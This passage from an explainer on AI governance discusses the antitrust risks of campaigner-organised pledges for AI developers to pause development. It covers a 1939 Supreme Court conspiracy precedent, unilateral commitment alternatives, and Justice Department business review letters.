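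The marchers' pledge would give a plaintiff more evidence of an agreement, because all the promises would take effect when the last company signed. Having campaigners collect the signatures would not necessarily protect the companies. In a 1939 case, a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked each to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy among distributors that complied knowing the others had also been asked. Unlike the cinema chain, protesters have no commercial interest in the result, but the companies signing would still be competitors.

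Campaigners can reduce the risk by asking for promises that don't depend on whether rivals sign. A company could promise to pause if its own model fails a published test, or to obey a limit that Congress sets. A promise to match the safeguards that rivals have publicly adopted is a little riskier, but each company still decides for itself. These promises are weaker as conditional commitments because they give a developer less assurance that its rivals will stop when it does.

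Campaigners could also ask each developer that cites antitrust law as an obstacle to submit a draft pacing agreement to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter would not prevent private lawsuits, but requesting one takes little effort and wouldn't require the developer to slow down first. A developer that refused to request one could no longer credibly cite antitrust law as its reason for not signing.
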